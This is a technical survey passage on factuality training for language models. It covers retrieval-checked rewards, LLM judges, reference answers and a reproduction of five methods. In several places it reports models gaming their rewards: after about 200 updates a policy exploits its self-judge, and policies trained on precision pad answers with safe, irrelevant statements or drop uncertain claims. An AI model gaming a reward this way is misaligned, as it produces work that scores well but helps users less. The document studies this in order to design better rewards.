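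Another approach is to monitor each problem for signs of trouble. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the share of the most common answer and how often that answer has changed in recent updates. Its method, TTRL-Guard, intervenes based on measures like these, without known answers. They can show that a majority is weak or unstable, but if a wrong answer wins every vote from the start, the problem looks the same as an easy one that the model solves correctly. Confident errors on factual questions are similarly hard to tell apart from correct answers.

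Telling those two cases apart requires information beyond the model's preferences. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a check by an external tool, so a false but popular answer will not necessarily win and then gain votes in later rounds.

He et al. tested whether a model can learn by checking its own work on a task where checking is much easier than solving. In the Countdown game, players combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Finding the expression takes search, but checking it only requires calculating its value. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base trained on 4,000 puzzles, with each model's judgments of its own solutions as the reward. Both did much better with this reward than with one based on certainty. After about 200 updates, the policy began to exploit the judge and the share of correct rewards dropped. That share then recovered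 to more than half, and the number of puzzles solved kept rising.

The quality of the judge still mattered. The 1.7B base model improved with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt. The instruction-tuned version improved with both, rising from just over 60 percent of the puzzles solved to more than 80 percent. He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward, although the model judges its own answers without a program or answer key. Its advantage comes from the arithmetic, which the model can check regardless of how it found the answer. A model can't check a claim about where someone was born this way, because it needs the same fact to check the claim as to make it.

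## Retrieval checks as a live reward: shorter answers, padding and cost

A program can look up a person's birthplace, though it can't calculate it. The biography experiments used this kind of check once, on a fixed set of answers, and turned the scores into pairs. The same check can instead score every new answer during reinforcement learning. Over many updates, the policy can then learn whatever raises the score, including shortcuts that make its answers worse. Training also has to wait for each check, so the time each check takes matters more.

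### From one Wikipedia page to web search

FActScore compares a biography with its subject's Wikipedia page, but many questions can't be answered from a single page. Two programs from 2024 cover a much wider range of subjects by searching the web. SAFE, by Wei and colleagues, splits an answer into claims and looks for evidence with Google Search. VeriScore, by Song, Kim and Iyyer, extracts only claims that a source could confirm, so it ignores opinions. It reads each sentence with the surrounding text, so it can turn "She won it twice" into a claim that names the person and the prize. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* that using the context this way avoids the extra revision steps in SAFE.

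On some subjects, the choice of source makes little difference. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search in SAFE's procedure for questions on 38 topics. Its counts of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported claims correlated at 0.82.

SAFE and VeriScore also measure how much an answer tells the reader. If $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims have support, and a good answer should contain about $K$ supported claims, then

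$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

With $K = 64$, an answer with five claims, all supported, scores 0.14, while an answer with 40 supported claims out of 50 scores 0.70. VeriScore sets $K$ to the median number of claims in models' answers to the same kind of question. Supported claims beyond $K$ don't raise $R$, so a long answer can lose many of them without lowering $R$.

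### Why precision alone rewards saying less

If the reward is precision, $S/T$, a one-claim answer gets the same reward as a fifty-claim answer when every claim in both is supported. Adding a claim raises expected precision only if that claim is more likely to be supported than the answer's average claim. The policy can therefore raise its expected reward by dropping its less certain claims, even if most of them are true.

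*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, from Meta and the University of Washington, proposes a reward with three terms:

$$R(y \mid x) = \frac{S}{1+T} + w_1 \log(1+S) + w_2\, \mathbb{I}[y \text{ beats the starting model's answer}]$$

The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, to avoid division by zero when an answer has no claims. The added 1 also favours longer answers. An answer with a single correct claim scores only 0.5. At a precision of 0.9, an answer with ten claims scores $9/11 = 0.82$ and one with thirty scores $27/31 = 0.87$, so adding claims at the same precision still raises the score, but by less each time.

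An extra claim raises the first term only if its chance of being supported is greater than the term's current value. With 27 supported claims out of 30, that chance has to be at least 87 percent. The second term rewards detail directly, which lowers the required chance to 86 percent with $w_1 = 0.01$ and to 78 percent with $w_1 = 0.1$.

The third term rewards relevance. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, offered to say more about immigration law, and then listed many correct facts about it. Such an answer scores well on precision and detail, so the third term adds a comparison: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes its own answer and judges whether the policy's answer is better. With $w_2 = 0.1$, winning this comparison adds as much reward as 10 points of precision.

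### Fixed pairs against live training

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering, using the most precise of ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions. They then trained this model in two ways on about 4,000 other questions. Llama 4 wrote all the questions, basing them partly on real users' requests.

For DPO, they sampled ten answers to each question, scored them with VeriScore, and paired the two with the largest difference in precision. The two answers had to differ by more than 0.1 in precision and, to keep DPO from shortening the answers, by no more than 10 percent in length. This gave 3,700 pairs.

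Live training used GRPO with four answers to each question. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| + DPO on fixed pairs | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
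| + Live reward: precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| + Live reward: precision, detail ($w_1 = 0.01$) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| + Live reward: precision, relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| + Live reward: all three ($w_1 = 0.01$) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| + Live reward: all three ($w_1 = 0.1$) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The published headline result is a gain of 23.1 points in precision with 23 percent more supported claims. Both figures come from the model trained on precision and relevance, without the reward for detail ($w_1 = 0$).

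DPO reached almost the same precision as this model, but GPT-4o preferred its answers much less often. The two models differ in both training method and selection criteria, because the researchers chose the DPO pairs by precision alone, while the live reward included relevance. A fairer comparison is with the model trained live on precision alone, which gave about four more supported claims per answer than DPO and had a win rate 6 points higher. Adding relevance to the live reward raised the win rate by another 11 points, so the relevance term may explain more of the difference in quality than live training does.

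### Padding

Supervised fine-tuning on the most precise answers cut the number of supported claims by a quarter. Under live training on precision alone, supported claims instead rose from 23.5 to 30.0, while unsupported ones fell from 22.1 to 10.1. The low win rate suggests that the policy had learned a different shortcut, adding safe statements that were less relevant to the question.

The detail term made this worse. Rewarding precision and detail together produced the most precise model in the table, with 63 percent more supported claims than the original, but also the lowest win rate. When the researchers read its answers, they found many true but general statements. Even with the relevance term, a large weight on detail brought the win rate back below 50 percent. Choosing a model only by precision and the number of supported claims would have meant picking one of the two with the most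 padding.

The main model's answers still contain some padding. Its printed answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York leaves out details that the original model had invented, such as the founder's name, but it gives the address twice and adds that this location makes the hospital "easily accessible to a large population".

The evaluation partly guards against overfitting to the reward, because the researchers trained with one implementation of VeriScore and tested with the original, which uses different models. But both implementations follow the same procedure, and no people checked the answers.

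### Credit only for answers without a contradiction

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A verifier compares the whole answer with retrieved documents, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

The binary reward removes the main incentive for padding. Under a precision reward, an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 can raise its score from 0.75 to 0.83 by adding 20 easy, supported claims. Under the binary reward, it scores 0 with or without the added claims if the documents contradict any of its original ones.

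The reward also doesn't increase with detail, and it is the same for an answer with one error as for one with twenty. If every sampled answer to a prompt contains an error, that prompt provides no signal. Longer answers are less likely to earn the reward. If each claim has an independent 95 percent chance of passing, an answer with ten claims earns it 60 percent of the time and one with thirty claims 21 percent of the time. In principle, this favours short answers more strongly than rewarding precision does.

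"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the same reward as a correct answer. A model trained on this reward alone could decline every question. Chen and colleagues rely on the penalty for moving away from the starting model to prevent this. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time, answers wrongly 60 percent of the time, and declines 10 percent of the time. With this penalty, the best policy rescales the starting probabilities according to reward, so correct answers and abstentions keep their 3-to-1 ratio. If training removes the wrong answers, the model is right 75 percent of the time and declines 25 percent of the time. If it had started at 2 percent correct and 8 percent declined, it would end up declining 80 percent of the time. Abstention therefore increases most on questions the model usually got wrong, provided it sometimes declined them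 to begin with.

Looking for contradictions is also more lenient than looking for support, and counts from Li and colleagues suggest how much this could matter. They had a 72-billion-parameter model check Wikipedia for evidence on claims that Qwen2.5-14B made when answering questions based on Wikipedia articles. The checker found support for 60 percent of the claims and contradictions for 9 percent, and left 31 percent undecided. FActScore would count the undecided claims as errors, but the binary reward doesn't penalize them. An invented detail about an obscure subject may therefore go unpenalized because no document mentions it.

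How often that happens depends on the documents. For each training prompt, Chen and colleagues searched Google for an existing answer to it, saved up to ten web pages, and dropped prompts with fewer than three. During training, the program searches only these saved pages. This avoids live web searches, but the pages may not cover new claims in the policy's answers. The program also checks each answer in one pass instead of checking every claim separately. The method processed two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time.

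### Results of the binary reward

Chen and colleagues trained the reasoning models Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. In their introduction, they report that their training cut the share of unsupported claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers from 76.2 to 45.8 percent. Training with a VeriScore reward reduced it to 51.7 percent, and DPO on VeriScore-ranked pairs to 66.9 percent. Elsewhere they put the untrained model at 61.9 percent, and the abstract gives a relative reduction of 39.3 percent. The relative size of the gain is therefore more reliable than the absolute figures. The number of correct claims stayed nearly the same, so any push towards short answers had little effect in this experiment.

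For short questions, the prompt told the model to say "I don't know" when unsure. Wrong answers fell by 44.4 percent on PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity, and by 21.7 percent on GPQA. The introduction gives an overall drop from 60.6 to 27.6 percent, which is larger than either reduction and so can't be their average. When the prompt asked for a best guess instead, accuracy held up, so the model seems to have learned when to decline without forgetting many answers.

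General skills also declined little with the binary reward. The AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4 percent, compared with 22.8 percent with the VeriScore reward, and Chen and colleagues found no loss in mathematics or code. Part of this stability comes from their stopping rule, which ended training once a checkpoint lost more than 10 percent on any of these tests. The VeriScore baseline may also have been weaker than the best available version, because its description mentions no relevance term and the Meta experiment had already shown that answers become less helpful without one.

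### What checking costs

Li and colleagues at Baidu timed three rewards on the same 50 answers. Both search-based rewards used the same 14-billion-parameter model to extract and verify claims. The table gives averages per answer. The last two columns are from the runs that made one call at a time.

| Reward | One call at a time (seconds) | In parallel (seconds) | Searches | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
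| FActScore | 198 | 10.6 | 52 | 55,700 |
| VeriScore | 235 | 10.9 | 33 | 335,900 |
| Knowledge-level consistency | 57 | 2.0 | 0 | 1,500 |

Parallel calls make all three much faster, but a training step has to score hundreds of answers. With FActScore as the reward, a step took 1,141 seconds, including 1,056 for scoring. With Li and colleagues' reward, it took 212 seconds, including 127 for scoring.

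More hardware can also solve the speed problem. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* cuts VeriScore's time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds by running searches and model calls in parallel. The models that extract and check claims ran on 32 H100 graphics processors, compared with 40 for training and running the policy.

### A reward that does its searches in advance

Li and colleagues' reward, which they describe as free of external knowledge, looks nothing up during training but depends on Wikipedia checks done beforehand. The base model first writes eight answers to each question, and a program extracts their claims. The 72-billion-parameter model then checks each claim against a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims become a checklist for the question, shortened to about 11 important items on average. The supported and contradicted claims also serve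 as training examples for a second model, which estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up. The 14B version of this model was right 83 percent of the time on a balanced test set.

During training, a verifier compares each new answer with the checklist. If $c$ items agree with the answer, $d$ contradict it and $m$ are missing from it, the factual part of the reward is

$$\kappa\,\frac{c}{c+d+m} + \gamma\,\frac{c}{c+d} + \mu\,\bar{s},$$

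where $\bar{s}$ is the second model's average score for the answer's claims. The best weights were $\kappa = \gamma = 1/4$ and $\mu = 1/2$. Further terms reward general quality and penalise answers of more than 850 tokens.

The signal is therefore reference-based, with the searches done in advance. It can only reward facts that the base model already produced in its eight answers, which avoids the risk of teaching it unfamiliar ones. Preparation took about 20 hours on four processors, bringing the total for a 100-step run to about 26 hours, compared with 32 for FActScore. The saving grows with longer or repeated runs. Li and colleagues say the same checklists and models can be reused for policies of other sizes, though they built separate sets for their 7B, 14B and 32B models.

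Their tests of each reward on its own show a trade-off between precision and detail. On questions made from Wikipedia articles, the base Qwen2.5-14B had a precision of 0.435 and a recall of 0.661, with $K = 32$. Rewarding only the second model's truth scores raised precision to 0.724 but lowered recall to 0.369. Rewarding only the checklist left precision at 0.424 and recall at 0.678. Combining the two rewards improved both measures over the base model, with a precision of 0.552 and a recall of 0.681.

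Li and colleagues also used their reward to choose DPO pairs, taking the best and worst of eight answers. These pairs raised a distilled reasoning model's FActScore from 48.7 to 54.9 percent, while pairs ranked by FActScore itself raised it to 53.0 percent. The difference in precision is small. But on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers, GPT-4.1 preferred the model trained on Li and colleagues' pairs to the starting model 57 percent of the time, and the model trained on FActScore-ranked pairs only 47 percent of the time. Including recall in the reward seems to produce pairs that harm the answers less. Training the same starting model with Intuitor, which rewards only the model's own certainty, gave a FActScore of 52.7 percent.

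The FActScore results are somewhat biased towards the method, because the evaluation used the same 72-billion-parameter model and the same copy of Wikipedia that had labelled the training claims. The results also show padding. When asked about the lawyer Amal Clooney, the trained model corrected the original model's errors about her birth date, her Oxford college and her American law school. But it also added that she "collaborates with international legal bodies" and speaks at conferences, and ended with general remarks on her legacy and on criticism of her.

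### Labelling the reasoning instead

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses no reward. Its model reasons as usual but labels each step as reliable or unreliable, then writes an answer from the reliable steps. At test time, the model estimates these labels itself, without looking anything up.

The training labels came from web search. VeriScore split each reasoning step into claims, calculated the share that the search results supported, and counted the step as reliable if that share was above a threshold. Thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best, so a "reliable" step could have support for fewer than half of its claims. GPT-5 then removed whatever depended on unreliable steps from each answer, which raised average precision from 67.8 to 79.8 percent in a sample of 1,000. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers. This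 is supervised training on reference-based labels, although its purpose is to teach the model to judge its own confidence.

They compared it with their own runs of the two retrieval rewards. The table gives averages over five sets of questions, as percentages.

| Training | Qwen3-8B: precision | Recall | $F_1$ | Llama-3.1-8B: precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
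| VeriScore reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| Binary reward | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 |
| Labelled reasoning | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 |

The labelled reasoning raised precision by 8 to 11 points. More surprisingly, the two rewards changed average precision by only −2.0 to +2.4 points across five models. The VeriScore reward added 0.1 points to Llama-3.1-8B, whereas *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports a 23.1-point gain for the instruction-tuned model of the same size. The binary reward removed about 6 percent of Qwen3-8B's unsupported claims, compared with the 39 percent that Chen and colleagues report. The question sets and graders differ, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Still, gaps this large suggest that the published gains depend heavily on the training setup. A missing term can't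 explain the VeriScore reward's small effect, because the version that Luo and colleagues describe includes precision, detail and relevance.

The results for labelled reasoning also need some caution, because VeriScore both supplied the labels and graded the answers, and GPT-5 both rewrote the training answers and ran the final grading. In an ablation on Qwen3-14B, $F_1$ averaged over the five sets was 67.5 before training, 68.0 with labels but the original answers, 69.7 with rewritten answers but no labels, and 73.1 with both. This indicates that the labels helped mainly when the answers used them.

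The method also makes answers much shorter. Qwen3-8B's answers lost 63 percent of their tokens, while its recall fell by only about 6 points. Some of the missing text was probably repetition or error. But recall doesn't count supported claims beyond the first $K$, so we can't tell from these figures how many true details were lost from answers that had more than $K$.

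## What a reference adds and what bias it brings

The verifiers in the retrieval experiments were language models that read documents before judging a claim. A model may be able to judge the claim correctly without the documents, so it is hard to tell how much they contribute. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reference contributes to the grading of complete answers by having the same models grade the same answers with and without a correct answer in the prompt.

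### Grading with and without an answer key

The dataset has 200 questions in 100 two-turn conversations. Forty are mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. The other 160 are new questions on business and finance, with reference answers by experts. Six models answered every question, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect, counting any answer with an error as incorrect. After dropping the 13 percent without a clear verdict, Krumdick and colleagues formed 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question.

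Five of the six models then acted as judges, with either no reference, an answer the judge had written itself, or the human-written answer in the prompt. Krumdick and colleagues told the judges that any reference was always correct. They measured agreement with the human verdicts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When the judges graded one answer at a time, kappa was between 0.24 and 0.47 without a reference, between 0.37 and 0.53 with the judge's own answer, and between 0.63 and 0.78 with the human-written one.

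The table gives kappa for the pairs. It separates the questions that the judge had answered correctly itself from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own | Human | Answered incorrectly: no reference | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
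| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

If the correct answer comes first in half the pairs, a kappa of $k$ means that the judge picks the correct answer about $(1+k)/2$ of the time. Without a reference, GPT-4o therefore labelled about 89 percent of pairs correctly on questions it could answer and 65 percent on the others. Phi-4 did no better than chance on questions it had got wrong. A judge's own answer helped only when it was right. The human reference closed most of the gap.

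Some of the benefit of giving the judge a reference comes from the study's design. The human graders had the same references and were told to grade as if they were correct, so a judge with the reference would agree with them even where the reference was wrong. The references do contain slips, such as a printed answer that uses a property value about 6,000 dollars below the one in the question, although the resulting ratio is the same after rounding.

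### Weak judges and wrong references

A good reference can make up for a weaker judge. When grading single answers, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references reached a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own references. On pairs the two were about equal, with F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.86. Comparing words with the reference is not enough, however, since a program that chose the answer with more overlap reached a kappa of at most 0.28 on the pairs.

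Krumdick and colleagues also tried GPT-4o's own answers as references, after people had confirmed they were correct. These worked nearly as well as human-written ones, so a developer may need people only to check references, not to write them.

Using unchecked references is risky. GPT-4 wrote the references in the original MT-Bench, and 15 of the 40 that Krumdick and colleagues examined were wrong or inconsistent. One makes a sign error and concludes that a triangle with an area of 3 has an area of 0. When judges received wrong references, they rejected many correct answers. References for unrelated questions didn't have this effect, so a slightly wrong reference can be worse than an irrelevant one. GPT-4o sometimes overruled a wrong reference, though, such as one that swapped the definitions of two kinds of retirement product.

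### When the policy labels its own pairs

These results matter most for self-rewarding training, which Yuan, Pang and colleagues proposed in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). The policy writes and grades several answers to a prompt, and DPO then trains it on the best and worst. The trained model writes and grades the answers for the next round. FLAME's helpfulness pairs came from a similar procedure.

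In this setup, the judge is weakest on the questions where the policy most needs correcting, and overall accuracy can hide this. If GPT-4o could answer 70 percent of the questions, about 82 percent of its labels would be right overall, but only 65 percent would be right on the questions it couldn't answer. Models trained to score answers had similar trouble. Krumdick and colleagues tested five of the best reward models on RewardBench and found kappas of 0.24 to 0.44, which correspond to 62 to 72 percent correct labels.

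Grading each answer separately adds more noise. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on answers to 5,000 prompts. The judges' ratings changed between runs and clustered near the top of the scale, which would produce many ties and near-ties.

Judges also tend to favour their own text. On average, judges in the Krumdick study accepted incorrect answers more often when the answers were their own. The gap was largest when the judge had no reference or one it had written itself, and a human reference reduced it. Some of the gap may reflect lack of knowledge rather than favouritism, since a model that got a question wrong is likely to make the same mistake when grading. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference when judges had reference answers.

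In self-rewarding training, the same model writes both answers in a pair, so a general preference for its own text would cancel out. But according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), later research links self-preference to how familiar a text is to the judge. The model would then favor the more typical of its two answers, and its grades would partly reflect its confidence. Self-grading would therefore share the main weakness of confidence scores, which is misconceptions that the model repeats across its samples.

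Using a different model as the judge removes self-preference but not shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated another judge's mistakes on health answers in 56 percent of their verdicts, about twice as often as expected if their errors were independent.

A small set of trusted labels can correct some of a judge's bias. However, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. The theorem is about measuring models' performance, not labelling pairs for training, but a self-rewarding model meets its condition because it judges itself.

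### What agreement with human votes measures

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give a figure for noise in a judge's labels. They took 155,577 pairs of answers from Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and had Gemini 3 Flash pick the better answer without seeing the votes. Its choices matched 68.12 percent of the votes.

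The votes are noisy too, so a 32 percent disagreement rate doesn't mean that 32 percent of the labels were wrong. If the votes and the judge each matched what most users would prefer 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, they would also agree on 68 percent of the pairs. Agreement with votes is also weak evidence that the preferred answer is true. A user who asks about an unfamiliar actress usually can't tell which biography has the right dates and may vote for the one that reads better, so a judge could match every vote and still prefer many false answers.

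The same study offers some evidence that votes are a poor guide to correctness. Driss and colleagues trained a small reward model on all the human votes and tested it on science, mathematics and coding pairs labelled by qualified people or automatic checks. Its loss was 0.663, compared with 0.693 for always giving both answers a probability of 0.5. The loss also penalises overconfidence, so the model may have ranked answers better than this suggests. When Driss and colleagues used a trusted set of such pairs to learn how much weight to give each vote, the loss fell to 0.557. The votes therefore contained useful information about correctness, but extracting it required trusted labels.

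A model trained on 110,000 Gemini labels did worse than one trained on 45,000 human votes. Simply combining the two sets was no better than using the human votes alone, but combining them with learned weights worked best.

### When a reference is only one good answer

A reference answer is most useful when only one answer is acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge without help had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect answers) of 0.645. Relevant background knowledge raised this to 0.852, and the reference answer raised it to 0.919. According to the paper, part of the advantage is mechanical, since a correct answer repeats the reference. For summaries, where many versions are acceptable, a reference made the judge flag more correct sentences as errors, though the increase was within the noise under one of the two scoring methods.

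*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) used one professional's financial model of a company as the answer key for grading another professional's model of the same company. The median score was only 0.33, so many differences from an expert's reference are not errors.

FActScore avoids part of this problem because it compares claims with a page about the subject, not with a reference biography. Two biographies can include different facts and both get full marks. But evidence usually helps a judge less than an answer key does. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested two Qwen3 judges on numerical answers about a type of solar cell. Evidence passages raised accuracy from 55.2 to 67.7 percent for one judge and from 49.2 to 70.5 percent for the other. Only 20.4 percent of the answers were correct, so rejecting all of them would have been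 more accurate, at almost 80 percent.

### Thin coverage

The source may also lack any evidence for some true claims. Let $c$ be the share of an answer's true claims that the source confirms. If the verifier makes no other errors, an answer with precision $p$ scores $c \cdot p$.

We can roughly estimate $c$ from Min and colleagues' results. Their web search confirmed 3 of 30 claims that Wikipedia did not support. If a tenth of all ChatGPT's unsupported claims were true, then for the rarest subjects, where Wikipedia supported 16 percent of all claims, it would miss about 8 of every 24 true claims. For the most common subjects, where it supported 80 percent, it would miss 2 of every 82. Thirty claims are too few for a precise figure, but the difference is large.

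This matters when a prompt lets the policy choose its subject, such as a request for a short biography of any novelist. An answer about a famous novelist, with a coverage of 0.97 and a precision of 0.8, scores 0.78. A flawless answer about a little-known novelist, with a coverage of 0.67, scores 0.67 and is rejected. Even if the prompt names the little-known novelist, the policy can raise its score by stating only the few facts on the page.

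Prompt selection can add to the imbalance before any scoring. Tian and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both left out prompts that had too few documents to check against. This prevents many wrong labels, but it keeps thinly documented subjects out of training.

Languages with a small Wikipedia should have the same difficulty. If thin coverage affects both answers equally, it mostly weakens the signal, since a coverage of 0.5 halves the difference between their scores. It becomes a bias when one answer uses internationally known facts and the other uses local ones. Checking the claims against English pages would improve coverage of international facts more than local ones, and the verifier would have to compare texts in two languages.

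### Better retrieval, more sources and an "undecided" label

Better retrieval can recover support that the verifier missed, for instance because it saw only five passages from a long page. It can't find facts that the source doesn't contain, but adding sources can supply them. When researchers reproduced five factuality methods in 2026, changing the evidence source changed the scores. But a larger collection contains more false statements, so the verifier has more chances to find apparent support for a myth.

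An "undecided" label separates claims that lack evidence from claims that the evidence contradicts. Li and colleagues' checker left 31 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's claims undecided, so even if all its firm verdicts were right, the true precision could be from 60 to 91 percent.

A developer then has to choose how undecided claims affect the score. In the novelist example, leaving them out gives the little-known novelist's biography a score of 1.0 and puts the pair in the right order. But, like the binary reward, this doesn't penalise invented claims that the reference doesn't cover. Counting undecided claims as errors does penalise them, but it brings back the bias towards well-documented subjects.

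A more cautious rule would keep a pair only if both ways of counting give the same order. This would drop the novelist pair and many others about obscure subjects. The policy would no longer learn to avoid those subjects, but it would also learn little about writing accurately on them.

### A political slant from factual labels

Bias can also appear when most of the labels are correct. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, then tested the models on political opinions.

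The researchers used four datasets: TruthfulQA, statements about Wikipedia subjects, science questions, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. They trained reward models on each dataset from three sizes of Pythia, an open base model, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. To test for political bias, they had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, in a similar style and length. The left-leaning statements had the higher average reward in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and larger models usually had a stronger slant.

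The table combines the general slant and the topic-specific slant from Fulay and colleagues' regression. A negative number means a higher reward for the left-leaning statement. The last column covers three existing reward models trained on human preferences. Their rewards are on different scales, so only the pattern within each column is comparable.

| Topic | Trained on factual datasets | Trained on human preferences |
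|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

The slant from factual training is small. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.23 gives the left-leaning statement on labour unions a 56 percent chance of being preferred. On climate change, the models trained on human preferences have the large slant.

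Political content in the factual datasets does not fully explain the slant, which appeared even after Fulay and colleagues removed that content. They had found it in about 2 percent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 percent of the other datasets. They also considered whether a reward model could learn to penalise words such as "not" if these were more common in both false and right-leaning statements. A simple model that uses only three-word sequences had a similar slant when trained on the machine-written facts, but not on the other three datasets, so wording explains at most part of the result.

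Fulay and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned associations with politicised topics during pretraining. They also acknowledge that the machine-written test statements could themselves be biased. Another possible explanation is that some statements, for instance on climate, include factual claims that are more accurate on one side. That would explain the death penalty results less well, because opinions on that topic depend largely on values and factual training favoured the right-leaning statements.

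## The 2026 reproduction of five factuality methods

The groups that developed these methods reported most of the gains described so far, and each group chose its own model, training data, test questions and grader. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, published in October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods, first in their original setups and then on one shared model and benchmark. They did not fully reproduce the results of any of the five. On the shared benchmark, no method made the model substantially more factual than it had been before training.

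The five methods are FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. The reproduction includes neither the 2023 Stanford method nor any method that scores answers only by the model's own confidence, so its results mainly concern reference-based signals.

### The five methods

| Method | Signal | What gets a score | Training | Abstention |
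|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Wikipedia passages | Whole answer | DPO on fixed pairs | No separate reward |
| FactAlign | Wikipedia passages | Whole answer and each sentence | KTO on good and bad answers | No separate reward |
| KnowRL | Known answers and a knowledge source | Final answer and the claims in the reasoning | GRPO | Scores between a right and a wrong answer |
| FactGRPO | Web search | Whole answer | A variant of GRPO | An answer without claims earns nothing for precision or detail |
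| FAITH | Known answers and agreement between samples | Short answer | PPO, an older reinforcement learning method | Credited by a test metric |

*FactAlign*, by Huang and Chen at National Taiwan University, labels single answers as good or bad instead of forming pairs. It trains on these labels with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO). Apart from weights, the loss for one answer is

$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y) - z_0]\big) \ \text{ if } y \text{ is good}, \qquad 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0 - h(y)]\big) \ \text{ if } y \text{ is bad}.$$

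Here $h(y)$ is the log-ratio from DPO, and $z_0$ is the policy's average KL divergence from the starting model. KTO compares a good answer's log-ratio with this average, whereas DPO compares it with the log-ratio of the other answer in the pair. An answer counts as good if its $F_1@100$ is above 0.75. The same loss also applies to each sentence, which counts as good only if all its claims are supported.

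Huang and Chen reported that three rounds of this training raised Gemma-2B's $F_1@100$ from 61.7 to 86.5. Most of the gain came from longer answers. Claims per answer doubled from 66.8 to 135.1, while precision rose only from 77.4 to 79.6 percent. Doubling the claims at the old precision would have given a score of about 87, by a rough calculation from these averages.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained reasoning models on questions with known answers. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. The model also gains or loses a point for its format, and earns up to one more for the share of claims in its reasoning that a knowledge source supports. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, the answer part of the reward averages $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$. Refusing earns 1, so answering scores higher on average only when $p$ is above two-thirds.

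Ren and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard questions with short factual answers. After training, wrong answers fell from 78.0 to 57.7 percent, but refusals rose by the same amount, from 20.3 to 40.7 percent. The number of correct answers stayed at five.

The paper's ablations suggest that the reward for refusing is the main cause. Rewarding only the format and the support for the reasoning left 80.7 percent of answers wrong. Rewarding the format and the final answer, with no check on the reasoning, reduced this to 60.7 percent. When Ren and colleagues kept the full reward but penalised refusals by a point, the rate rose to 78.7 percent.

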